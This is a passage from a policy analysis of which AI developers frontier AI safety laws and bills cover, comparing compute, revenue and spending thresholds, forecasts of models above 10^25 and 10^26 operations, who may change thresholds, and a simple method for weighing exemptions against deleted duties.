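But the FRONTIER Act would cover some developers that the framework would leave out. If B spent $800 million a year instead of $1.5 billion, it could still easily pay for its $300 million training run, and it would remain in the FRONTIER Act's base tier. It would meet neither of the framework's money tests, however, so it would have no obligations under the framework.

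D is exempt under all four texts because its models used 5×10^24 operations each and none of the texts has a clause extending coverage to distilled models. Anthropic's framework would create channels for companies like A to tell the government and each other about attempts to copy their models. If D distilled A's model without permission, A might report it, but D would still have no safety duties.

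A state might want to cover D, perhaps by restoring the distillation clause that New York dropped. The FRONTIER Act could prevent that. Rep. Trahan's office says states could not impose new obligations on AI developers concerning "frontier AI" catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. New York could still regulate D if "frontier AI" means only models above 10^26 operations, but if the term is broader, Congress would have exempted D nationwide. The leaked draft would also override state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting.

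This makes mistakes in a federal coverage provision more serious than mistakes in a state one, because another state can cover a company that California leaves out. Anthropic argued in June that Congress should override state safety laws only if it enacts a rigorous federal regime, and then only on the specific matters that regime handles. That condition is sensible and should apply to coverage as well as duties. A demanding federal law would poorly serve the people it protects if it left out a dangerous developer that states could otherwise regulate.

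### David Sacks and the 10^25 line

The main public dispute over these thresholds is about Anthropic's choice of 10^25. In October, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized the leaked draft in a post quoted by 24/7 Wall St. He said some of its ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", but warned that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

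David Sacks added figures to his argument on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), leading models use about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Sacks argued that the rules would therefore reach developers of much less capable systems. Well-funded labs could absorb the cost more easily than small ones, which would help the established companies.

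A compute threshold of 10^25 would by itself cover many startups, but Anthropic's framework also requires high AI revenue or research spending. This financial test narrows coverage more than the compute threshold does. A startup that trained such a model, earned $100 million and spent $200 million on research would have no obligations under the framework. The companies that the lower threshold adds look more like C, which could afford a safety team.

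This reply works for the framework but only partly for the leaked draft, which Sacks was targeting in his October post. The draft defines a frontier developer by compute alone, so a startup that had spent $10 million on one training run would be in the base tier whatever its revenue. The $500 million test would exempt it from the heavier duties, so the burden might be small, but Sacks is right that the draft covers developers well below the frontier. Anthropic could fix this by applying the framework's financial test to both tiers.

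The draft's method of counting operations could widen its reach further. Its total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning", much as California's does. It also shares California's ambiguity about whether a company that fine-tunes another developer's model must count that developer's operations, though one more sentence would settle this. The ambiguity matters more at 10^25 operations, because companies can already download models above that line. Someone could argue that a startup that fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B had trained a frontier model, even if the startup spent only a few thousand dollars.

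Sacks's figure of 10^27 is less persuasive. If most of the Claude models released in 2026 used 10^26 operations or less, even a threshold of 10^26 would miss some of the most capable models in the world. This is good evidence for a threshold below 10^26, although it doesn't show that Anthropic's proposed 10^25 is the right one. It also makes it harder to read the proposal as an attempt by Anthropic to burden only its competitors, since the lower threshold would cover many of its own models.

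Sacks's objection about fixed costs would be stronger if Congress adopted the 10^25 threshold with no financial test, or with a very low one. The framework's financial test exempts ordinary startups but still covers B, because a company can also meet the test by spending $1 billion on research.

### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

None of these texts is law. The Great American AI Act remains a discussion draft, and its frontier-model provisions continue in the FRONTIER Act. King reports that the House referred the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. The bill was still before Congress in October, according to Stanciuc, and Amodei was still asking for federal legislation at the end of November. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. If the bill has not passed by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it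 and could change any of its thresholds.

A smaller Obernolte bill, H.R. 9363, had moved further by July. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0, according to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*. It would set up a voluntary reporting program and let the program's director decide which developers count as frontier. Giving an official that discretion is less controversial when participation is voluntary.

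Anthropic's framework is a company's recommendation, and the leaked draft has no sponsor or bill number. Rijo found that the draft never names Anthropic, leaves its findings section empty and gives several possible titles in brackets. But Anthony Cimino, in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, confirmed that the draft translates the framework into legislative language and that Anthropic had shared it with a few congressional offices. Anthropic may also change the wording on coverage when it revises the provisions on state law, particularly since the draft's base tier omits the financial test that the company recommended in June.

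## What happens to a fixed threshold as AI advances, and who may change it?

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model to pass 10^25 operations, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. During 2024, developers announced about two more a month. A threshold that once covered only the largest model in the world now covers dozens, and the same could happen to 10^26.

### How many models have passed each threshold

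In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 operations and another 22 that might be. The 33 come from twelve developers. Seven are American (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, NVIDIA and Inflection), three are Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu AI), and the others are France's Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco.

Only two models on the list, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26. The estimate for Grok-3, released in February 2025, is 4.6×10^26. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is 1.5×10^26, but Epoch calls that figure speculative and thinks the true one could be as low as 5×10^25. Epoch has since estimated Grok 4 at about 5×10^26. Some outside estimates also place an OpenAI model above 10^26, so the public evidence suggests that two or three developers have trained models above that level.

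The true totals are probably higher by now, since Epoch can only estimate training compute for models that it knows about.

### Two forecasts from 2025

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) started with the total computing power AI companies would have. They assumed this total would grow about fourfold a year, allocated 30 to 40 percent of it to training models that companies release, and divided that share among large and small models in the same proportions as in the past.

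Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) started with the largest training run instead. It projected what companies would spend on that run, how much computing power the money would buy and how long the run would last, then estimated how many other models would use close to as much computing power.

| Total by the end of | Kumar and Manning, above 10^25 | Kumar and Manning, above 10^26 | Epoch AI, above 10^26 |
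|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) | about 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) | about 30 (10 to 80) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | not given here |
| 2029 | no forecast | no forecast | 235 (61 to 528) |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90 percent intervals, while Epoch's come from a cautious scenario and an aggressive one. Both forecasts count only models in Epoch's database of notable models, so they leave out obscure ones. Epoch counts a base model and its later post-trained versions as one model.

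The forecast for 10^25 was roughly on track when Epoch compiled its list. Epoch had found 24 models above that threshold by the end of 2024 and 33 by the middle of 2025, a pace that would give about 42 by the end of the year.

The forecasts for 10^26 look too high so far. Epoch's estimates place three models above that threshold, all released by July 2025. That known total is at the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range for 2025. In September 2026, a summary from Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run and put the growth of frontier training compute at about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest run would have reached about 3×10^27 by then.

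One explanation is that developers changed how they use their chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies put a lot of computing power into experiments to find better methods before committing to a long training run. xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Anthropic's statement that most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 operations is consistent with this explanation.

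The other explanation is secrecy. If David Sacks is right that leading models now use about 10^27 operations, the public estimates leave out several very large runs. Outsiders can't tell how much each explanation contributes, which makes it harder to decide whether the threshold needs to change. The forecasts for 2028 and later could still be right if companies go back to larger runs.

These are also counts of models, while most of the burden of these laws falls on developers. Epoch's list has almost three models per developer. If that ratio held, 235 models above 10^26 would come from about 85 companies. The number of companies could be much lower if the same few keep releasing most of the large models.

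### Why a fixed threshold covers more companies

Each new generation of models uses more compute, and companies behind the leaders reach the same levels a year or two later. If developers C and D both increased their training compute fivefold a year, C would go from 6×10^25 to 10^26 operations in about four months, and D would go from 5×10^24 to 10^26 in under two years.

The cost of crossing the threshold also falls. Kumar and Manning's forecast uses an estimate that chips become 1.65 times as efficient each year. If prices fell at the same rate, a run of 10^26 operations that cost $104 million in 2024 would cost about $14 million in 2028. At that price, the threshold would no longer exempt many startups and universities.

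Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls this "scope creep". Kumar and Manning warn that it could strain the agencies that enforce these laws and overburden a growing number of developers. They suggest that governments either hire more staff and lighten the duties for less risky models, or exempt some models.

A fixed revenue threshold also covers more companies over time. Suppose a developer has 1 percent of an AI market worth $20 billion, or $200 million in revenue. If the market triples and the developer keeps the same share, its revenue rises to $600 million and it passes California's $500 million threshold. Inflation has a smaller effect. At 3 percent a year, $500 million in ten years will be worth about $370 million in today's money. SB 53's definition doesn't adjust for this.

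This matters less than the change in compute, because a company with $500 million in revenue can still afford a safety framework, whatever its rank in the market.

### Should the compute threshold go up or down?

Whether a threshold should rise or fall as AI advances depends on what it is for. If legislators want to cover only the leading developers, it has to rise as training runs grow. If they want to keep covering models with a particular dangerous ability, it has to fall, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less compute.

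The table starts both kinds of threshold at 10^26 operations. It assumes that the largest runs grow fivefold each year and that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a rate near the low end of current estimates.

| Year | Threshold that follows the leaders | Threshold that follows a fixed ability |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2027 | 5×10^26 | 3.3×10^25 |
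| 2028 | 2.5×10^27 | 1.1×10^25 |

After two years, the two thresholds differ by a factor of 225. Over time, a law that stays at 10^26 covers more companies behind the leaders and misses more models with the ability that the threshold originally captured.

The extra companies may still pose risks. A model trained with 10^26 operations in 2028 will probably be more capable than one trained with as many in 2025, even if it is far behind the best models of 2028. The Center for Data Innovation objects that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred. This is a good argument for lighter duties if those systems are safe, but their number alone doesn't show that they are.

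### Who may change the numbers

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study of the three state laws by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, describes mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. But each law's compute threshold is itself a prescriptive rule that someone has to keep up to date.

| Law or bill | Who may change the compute threshold | Direction |
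|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission, by delegated act | up or down |
| California, SB 53 | legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | up or down |
| New York, amended RAISE Act | legislature, on the most natural reading | up or down |
| Illinois, SB 315 | legislature, unless another provision delegates the power | up or down |
| FRONTIER Act | an under secretary of commerce, by regulation | up only |
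| FRONTIER Act | Congress, by passing another law | up or down |

A *delegated act* lets the European Commission change specified details of an EU law without a full new law. It takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the AI Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change the threshold. Better algorithms could justify lowering it, and cheaper hardware could justify raising it. The Act's official text still set the threshold at 10^25 in July 2026.

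California's Department of Technology has no power to update the definitions itself, and legislators dropped a similar power for the attorney general while revising SB 53. The department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but legislators can ignore its advice.

Even if legislators agree with the department, a bill based on its first report would have to pass in 2027 and would normally not take effect until January 2028. At fivefold annual growth, the largest training run would by then be five times as big as when the department wrote the report.

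The California Department of Technology's instructions also point toward a higher threshold. The department says the law calls for a definition of a frontier model that applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". A cheap distilled model that can help make a weapon may be dangerous without being at the frontier. The department could still warn legislators about such models, but the law does not call for a definition that would cover them.

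The department must also align its recommendations with any definition in a federal law or regulation, as far as that is consistent with the purposes of SB 53. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and the under secretary raised the threshold to 10^27, the department would have to recommend 10^27 for California too, unless it could show that doing so conflicted with those purposes.

In New York, the oversight office's limited power to write rules probably does not include changing the definition of a frontier model, so legislators would have to change it. Illinois also sets its thresholds in statute, and a state agency can change them only if the legislature has given it that power. The Center for Data Innovation's comparison mentions no such power in Illinois.

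The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations "or the adjusted threshold set by Commission regulation". A new commission could therefore change the number without a vote in the legislature.

### The FRONTIER Act's power to raise thresholds

The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds. The US House text requires a review at least every two years, after which the under secretary must publish a decision on whether an increase is warranted. An increase would take effect at least 180 days after the under secretary published the final rule.

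The bill's criteria for these decisions don't fit the power it grants. The official must choose the thresholds that best cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, taking into account advances in algorithms, among other things. But when better algorithms make dangerous models cheaper to train, the right response is often to lower the threshold, which the official cannot do.

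Suppose that in 2028 developer D trains a model with 2×10^25 operations, and government tests show that the model gives expert help with biological weapons. The under secretary could conclude that the threshold was five times too high to cover D, but the only remedy would be to ask Congress for a new law. If the FRONTIER Act also stopped states from covering D, D would remain uncovered while Congress decided.

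An increase could also be hard to reverse. If the official raised the threshold to 10^27 and models at 3×10^26 then proved dangerous, the bill would not clearly let the official lower it back to 10^26. Agencies can usually repeal their own rules, so a court might accept a repeal that restored the original number, but the bill would not let the official go below 10^26.

A serious argument for a raise-only power is that Congress would decide the law's widest reach, and an unelected official could only narrow it. Without that limit, an official might react to one alarming incident by lowering the threshold to 10^25, which would raise the number of covered models from 24 to 77 on Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026. Small companies would bear much of the cost. Under a raise-only power, C can plan its next model knowing that it will stay exempt below 10^26 unless Congress changes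 the law.

The restriction also addresses part of Sacks's complaint that a compute threshold will eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. As training gets cheaper, the official could exempt companies that have crossed the threshold but pose little danger, without waiting for Congress.

However, an official who can only raise the threshold can still raise it too far. One who wanted to please the industry could raise it to 10^27 today and exempt every model whose training compute is publicly estimated at above 10^26, including Grok 4. The bill's criteria would give opponents grounds to sue, but a court might defer to the official's technical judgment, especially when so little is known about training compute.

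A threshold that is too low is also more likely to be noticed than one that is too high. A company burdened unnecessarily knows about it and can complain to the Commerce Department and to Congress, but the people at risk from a dangerous model usually don't know that it has gone unreviewed. The bill therefore makes it easy to raise a threshold that is too low and hard to lower one that is too high, which may go unnoticed until somebody gets hurt.

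Congress could allow decreases and still protect small firms. For example, it could let the official lower the threshold only after tests showed a specific dangerous ability in models below it. The threshold could never go below 10^25, and any decrease would expire after a year unless Congress extended it. The bill already puts time limits on emergency orders to withdraw a model, so a temporary decrease would fit its approach.

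### Thresholds that follow the leaders

A relative threshold would move automatically. Kumar and Manning consider one that covers every new model whose training compute is at least a tenth of the largest run so far. They forecast that it would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a range of 6 to 35. If the cutoff were about a third of the largest run instead, it would cover 6 to 8.

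Keeping the number of covered companies steady would help an agency plan its staff and budget. It would also keep the law focused on the companies most likely to encounter new dangers first. But the threshold each company faces would depend on other companies' decisions.

Suppose A's model, at 5×10^26 operations, is the largest in the world. The threshold is then 5×10^25, which covers A, B and C. If A trains its next model with 5×10^27 operations, the threshold rises to 5×10^26 and exempts new models the size of B's and C's. Those models are no safer than before, and C's may be more dangerous if its methods have improved. If A instead stopped training larger models, the threshold would stay at 5×10^25 and gradually cover more companies, as a fixed one does.

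A regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, 5×10^26, is one of its speculative estimates, which it warns could be off by a factor of 30 either way. A threshold set at a tenth of that run could therefore belong anywhere between about 1.7×10^24, which would cover D, and 1.5×10^27, which would exempt B. The regulator would need confidential reports from the leading developers, and would then have to publish a number early enough for other companies to plan around it. Kumar and Manning suggest a version that fixes the threshold for three months at a time. This would keep it current, but a developer whose training run lasted longer than three months might not know at the start whether its model would be covered.

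Someone also has to decide how close to the leading models a model must be to count as frontier. Epoch has at different times defined a frontier model as one in the top five or the top ten by training compute at its release. The choice makes little difference in a database, but a law that used the top ten instead of the top five could require five more companies to hire auditors.

Kumar and Manning note that the choice between fixed and relative thresholds depends partly on whether danger comes from a model's absolute training compute or from its position relative to the frontier. The right choice may also depend on the duty. A relative threshold suits a duty to look for abilities that no model has had before, since the leading developers will probably find them first. If the duty is to prevent a known kind of attack, a fixed threshold fits better, because a model that can carry out the attack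 remains dangerous even after a rival trains a bigger one.

### Reviews due by January 2027

The California Department of Technology's first report on the definitions is due on January 1, 2027. The department stopped accepting public comments on June 1, 2026. In August, the official register, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no completed report.

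Two other yearly California reports should start at about the same time. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a summary of critical safety incidents, and the attorney general must publish one of reports from employees. These could show whether companies above the threshold are having serious problems. They will be much less useful for deciding whether to lower it, because developers below 10^26 operations do not have to report anything.

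State officials have also published a separate review that could make the threshold less important. On November 18, the Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations from the state's Government Operations Agency. They include independent safety testing, a state power to order emergency shutdowns, and baseline standards for "all AI companies".

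The press release gives no compute or revenue threshold for those standards. Read literally, they would apply to D for the first time, and also to a two-person startup that fine-tunes a small open model. If legislators take up the recommendations, they will have to define "AI company" and decide whether every company needs the same testing.

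## How can a change in coverage be weighed against the loss of a duty?

Legislators who want to make a frontier AI bill easier to pass can cover fewer developers or require less of those they cover. No established method exists for comparing the two. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) listed both the deleted audit requirement and the higher revenue threshold among the changes that had narrowed SB 53, but it did not estimate the effect of either.

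Researchers have begun to score AI policies, but for purposes other than weighing coverage against duties. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) confirms that legislators have no standardized way to compare bills. It rates how strongly a text emphasizes each of five goals, such as safety and national security, and deliberately does not rate whether the policy would work. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) scores the written provisions of seven countries and the EU, but not their enforcement or results. Raising a bill's compute threshold from 10^26 to 3×10^26 would probably barely change a score based on emphasis, even if it exempted half the covered developers.

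Economists' research on exemptions for small firms and regulators' work on setting reporting thresholds come closer to what legislators need. They suggest a rough method that uses only multiplication and addition.

### The value of a law

Each duty removes some of the risk from each developer it applies to. Adding up those reductions gives the value of the law:

> value = the sum, over every developer and every duty, of risk share × fraction of that risk the duty removes × coverage

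Coverage is 1 if the duty applies to the developer and 0 if it doesn't, so a developer's coverage can differ from duty to duty. In *Does Size Matter?*, a paper on small-business exemptions, Bradford distinguishes between exemptions from a whole regulatory scheme and exemptions from a single requirement. B's exemption from writing a safety framework in California is the narrower kind, because B still has to report incidents.

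Deleting a duty removes one term for every developer it applied to, while exempting a developer removes all of that developer's terms and doesn't change those of other developers.

Suppose a law has five duties that each remove the same amount of risk. Deleting one duty reduces the law's value by 20 percent. Exempting firms that account for 3 percent of the risk reduces it by 3 percent, even if they are 45 of the 50 firms in the industry. If the exempt firms account for 25 percent of the risk, exempting them reduces the law's value more than deleting the duty does.

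If a law covers everyone, exempting some firms reduces its benefit more than deleting a duty does when those firms' share of the risk is larger than the duty's share of the benefit. In the invented bill with a framework, incident reports and an audit, exempting B is worse than deleting the audit if B has 15 percent of the covered risk and the audit provides 10 percent of the benefit.

The fractions are harder to add up than this suggests, because duties depend on each other. An audit of whether a company follows its safety framework is worthless if the law doesn't require a framework. Incident reports may reveal some of the failures an audit would find. The fraction for a deleted duty should therefore be the share of protection lost when the other duties stay in place.

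### Counting firms and counting harm

Regulators in other fields often compare the share of firms that a threshold exempts with the share of activity it exempts. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Home Mortgage Disclosure (Regulation C)* (2020) estimated the effect of raising the number of mortgages a lender could make each year before it had to report data about them. These are its estimates for banks, credit unions and other lenders that take deposits.

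| Reporting threshold | Lenders still reporting | Share of previously reported loans still reported |
|---|---|---|
| 25 loans a year | about 4,120 | 100% |
| 100 loans a year | about 2,480 (60%) | 96% |
| 250 loans a year | about 1,340 (32%) | 89% |

At the highest of these thresholds, two-thirds of the lenders would stop reporting but only a ninth of the loans would disappear from the data.

However, the national figure doesn't show where the losses would fall. Opponents told the bureau that small lenders do a disproportionate share of their business in rural and underserved areas. One state attorney general warned that the change would nearly end the state's ability to enforce fair-lending law in small rural markets. Frontier AI could have the same problem. A developer that accounts for 3 percent of the total risk might account for 30 percent of the biological risk if its models were unusually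 good at biology. It therefore helps to estimate risk shares separately for each kind of harm.

Reported greenhouse gas emissions are similarly concentrated in the largest facilities. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, set its reporting threshold at 25,000 metric tons a year, which it estimated would cover about 10,000 facilities and 85 percent of emissions. It found that a threshold of 10,000 tons would be harder on small businesses. In 2023, the 633 largest reporting facilities produced 66.4 percent of reported emissions, according to EPA's *GHGRP Emissions Ranges*. Raising the threshold to a million tons would have limited reporting to those 633 facilities and left out about a third of the reported emissions.

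That program also faces a much bigger cut than a higher threshold would make. The agency's head announced in September 2025 that it would seek to end the program, according to EDGI's *Trends and Accountability in EPA Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Data* (2026). If the duty to report ended, the agency would lose every facility's data, including the data it uses to work out what a threshold leaves out.

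These regulators can count tons of carbon dioxide, which do the same damage whoever emits them, or mortgages, which each lender can tally. AI has no such unit, so anyone who applies the formula to frontier developers has to guess the risk shares.

### An example from New York

Suppose, for illustration, that A has 80 percent of the risk, B 10 percent, C 7 percent and D 3 percent. Suppose also that the lighter duties for smaller frontier developers are worth 30 percent of the full set. To isolate the effect of coverage, assume the full duties are equally strong in both versions of the RAISE Act.

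The June 2025 text covered A, B and D, so it kept 80 + 10 + 3 = 93 percent of the value the same duties would have if they covered everyone. The amended law covers A fully and gives B the lighter duties, so it keeps 80 + (0.3 × 10) = 83 percent. The coverage edits reduce the value by 10 percentage points, 7 from B and 3 from D.

### What developers would do without the law

Precautions that a developer would take anyway don't count as a benefit of the law. Large developers already publish safety frameworks and test their models, so a duty to do these things may change their behavior less than a newer lab's.

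Suppose A would voluntarily achieve 70 percent of what the duties are meant to achieve, B 30 percent, C 20 percent and D 10 percent. The law can then add at most 30 percent for A, 70 percent for B, 80 percent for C and 90 percent for D.

| Developer | Risk share | Already achieved | Left for a law to add | June 2025 text adds | Amended law adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70% | 24 | 24 | 24 |
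| B | 10 | 30% | 7 | 7 | 2.1 |
| C | 7 | 20% | 5.6 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 10% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 39.3 | 33.7 (86%) | 26.1 (66%) |

The gap between the two versions is now about 19 points instead of 10. A still has most of the risk, but the law changes A's behavior less, so exempting the others matters more.

Some evidence suggests that less-regulated developers take fewer precautions. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that US government tests found models from DeepSeek, which fell below SB 53's compute threshold, far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But this evidence comes from only one such company, and a safety framework covers more than resistance to jailbreaks.

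The 70 percent figure for A may be too high. CSIS collects several ratings of the leading companies' voluntary practices, and most are poor. The Future of Life Institute found that only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harm. SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, gave the top-scoring company 34 percent. That score measures something different from the table, but it is a reason to try a lower number. If A would achieve only 34 percent by itself, the June text keeps 92 percent of the possible value and the amended law keeps 81 percent, so the gap shrinks to 11 points.

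Voluntary practice can also get worse. CSIS gives the example of Anthropic's decision not to release its Mythos model publicly in April 2026, which no authority could have compelled. Another company might have released it. If competition cut A's voluntary effort from 70 percent to 40 percent, the amount a law could add at A would double, from 24 to 48. The baseline should therefore be what developers would do voluntarily over the life of the law, which may be less than they do now.

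The baseline also includes other laws. California's SB 53 already imposes the full duties on A and the lighter ones on B. Compared with that, the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have added the rest of B's duties and all of D's, worth 7.6 of the 39.3 available points. The amended version covers the same developers as SB 53, so it adds no coverage, but its duties still add something, such as the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

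### The four developers under every text

The next table applies the same invented numbers to all the main texts and to a Michigan bill, H.B. 4668. According to CSIS, the Michigan bill has no threshold in operations. It covers a developer that spent over $5 million on computing for a model and over $100 million on computing for its models in the previous 12 months.

The first score is the share of the possible value that a text's coverage keeps. The second is that share after subtracting what developers would do anyway. In both scores, full duties have the same weight in every text, and lower-tier duties have 30 percent of that weight. B and D are assumed to have trained their models within the past year.

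| Text | A | B | C | D | Score | Score after voluntary practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | full | full | full, unless it rebuts the presumption | exempt, unless designated | 97 | 93 |
| SB 1047, February 2024 | full | full | full if its model performs well enough | full if a model performs well enough | 90 to 100 | 79 to 100 |
| SB 1047, August 2024 | full | full | exempt | exempt | 90 | 79 |
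| SB 53, early July 2025 | full | full | exempt | exempt | 90 | 79 |
| SB 53, after July 16, 2025 | full | exempt | exempt | exempt | 80 | 61 |
| SB 53, as enacted | full | lower tier | exempt | exempt | 83 | 66 |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | full | full | exempt | full | 93 | 86 |
| RAISE Act, amended | full | lower tier | exempt | exempt | 83 | 66 |
| Illinois SB 315 | full | lower tier | exempt | exempt | 83 | 66 |
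| Michigan H.B. 4668 | full | full | exempt, unless its yearly total passes $100 million | full | 93 | 86 |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause | full | full | exempt | exempt | 90 | 79 |
| Great American AI Act draft | full | exempt | exempt | exempt | 80 | 61 |
| FRONTIER Act | full | lower tier | exempt | exempt | 83 | 66 |
| Anthropic's framework | full | full | full | exempt | 97 | 93 |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | full | lower tier | full | exempt | 90 | 81 |

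The scores do not rank the laws, because they leave out the strength of the duties. The August 2024 version of SB 1047 and the early July 2025 version of SB 53 get the same score, though only SB 1047 would have banned some releases. A lower tier can also be worth more or less than 30 percent. The FRONTIER Act's lower tier, for example, is probably worth more than California's because its reports must cover risk assessments.

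The table also treats A as a single block, which hides one large effect. Suppose models below 10^26 operations account for a quarter of A's risk, or 20 points, as much as B, C and D have together. The July 16 version of SB 53 covered those models by default, and the enacted law does not. If no duty applies to them, the enacted version scores 63 (60 for A's larger models and 3 for B), while the July 16 version scores 80. Under these assumptions, the September edits lost 17 points of coverage, whereas the table shows a gain of 3.

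Company-wide duties such as cybersecurity would still reduce some of the risk from A's smaller models, so the loss would be less than 17 points. But someone who checks only which companies a bill covers would miss the loss. Putting a developer's larger and smaller models in separate rows would show it.

### When one amendment changes both

Amendments often reduce coverage and duties together, which makes it unclear how much of the loss to attribute to each. Suppose a law starts with a value of 1, and an amendment cuts coverage to 0.8 of the risk and the duties' effect to 0.7 of its original level. The new value is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so the total loss is 0.44.

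| Order of counting | Loss from coverage | Loss from duties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage first | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Duties first | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Average | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

Cutting coverage causes a smaller loss if the duties are already weaker, since an exempt developer then escapes less. With correct arithmetic, a senator who wants to defend the coverage edit can therefore report a loss of 0.14 by counting it last, while an opponent can report 0.20 by counting it first.

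The average is a fair way to split the loss when the edits come as a package. It is the simplest case of the *Shapley value*, a game theory method for dividing a joint result among its causes. With more edits, the method averages over every possible order, which is tedious by hand (five edits have 120 orders) but easy for a computer.

If the edits came at different times, their actual order may be more informative. In California, for example, the edit that exempted B came before the one that deleted the audit. Someone deciding whether to restore just one provision needs to know what it would add to the law as it now stands, rather than the average.

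### Uncertain risk shares

Koessler and colleagues warn that estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, so it is safer to try several sets of risk shares and see whether the answer changes.

The table makes this comparison for the New York amendments, under the same assumptions about voluntary practice. The last column gives the break-even point, which is the share of the June text's value that a deleted duty would have to provide for removing it to lose as much value as the coverage edits.

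| Risk shares of A, B, C and D | June 2025 text | Amended law | Break-even value of a deleted duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95, 3, 1, 1 | 98% | 90% | 8% |
| 80, 10, 7, 3 | 86% | 66% | 23% |
| 50, 20, 15, 15 | 78% | 35% | 55% |

If New York's abandoned release ban would have provided 30 percent of the June text's value, dropping it was worse than the coverage edits under the first two sets of shares but not under the third. The answer therefore depends on how much of the risk lies outside the largest companies, and people who disagree about the amendments could at least say which set of shares they believe.

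Using the most likely share can also be misleading. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that D has 1 percent of the risk and a 10 percent chance that it has 40 percent, perhaps because its models turn out to be very good at designing pathogens. The most likely share is 1 percent, but the expected loss should be estimated from the average, which is (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 40) = 4.9 percent, almost five times as high.

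Exempting a developer also makes it harder to learn its share of the risk. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policies. A developer that reports nothing contributes none of that evidence, so a reporting duty that takes little work can be worth imposing even on a developer that is probably safe.

### Exemptions can move the risk

Changing who is covered may also change the risk shares, which have been held fixed so far. Kaplow (2017) explains in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* that exempt firms can cause a disproportionate share of the harm because they are unregulated and because harmful activity moves to them. He cites research suggesting that US air quality suffered when production shifted to new small plants that inspectors rarely visited.

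Suppose the full duties would halve the risk from any developer. Exempting D, which has 3 points of risk, then leaves 1.5 points more risk than covering it would. If customers who want fewer restrictions also leave A for D and take another 5 points of risk with them, the exemption leaves a further 2.5 points, for a total of 4. An estimate based on D's share of the risk before the exemption would miss more than half of this increase.

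Kaplow adds that fines and lawsuits may deter small firms less, since they cannot pay for all the harm they cause and have less of a reputation to lose. This weakens the argument that small developers can safely be exempted from duties because their victims could sue. D, with $200 million in revenue, could not pay for a $10 billion disaster.

Firms may also adjust their size to stay exempt. *Threshold-based-exemption in environmental regulation and firms dynamics* found that 40 percent of the firms it studied benefited from an emissions exemption, and that firms clustered around the threshold. An AI developer could do this easily, because cutting a planned training run from 1.01×10^26 operations to 9.9×10^25 reduces compute by only 2 percent and probably makes little difference to the model.

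But in Kaplow's model, a firm that cuts its output to escape regulation may increase or reduce total harm, because it causes more harm per unit but produces fewer units. He concludes that higher compliance costs do not necessarily justify a wider exemption. An AI developer that cut its training run to a tenth of the planned size might end up with a much less dangerous model, but one that trimmed it by 2 percent would escape the duties with almost the same capabilities.

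### The cost of covering harmless developers

Wider coverage always scores better if only risk is counted, so the comparison also needs to include compliance costs. Bradford argues for exemptions because part of those costs is fixed. According to AcaWiki's summary of his paper, the cost of complying does not shrink in proportion to a firm's size, but the benefit of regulating the firm does, so below some size the cost exceeds the benefit. Bradford finds a similar result for tiers with lighter requirements. *Tax Policy Missing Middle*, a related paper on taxation, finds that exempting many firms can be best even if some others shrink to qualify.

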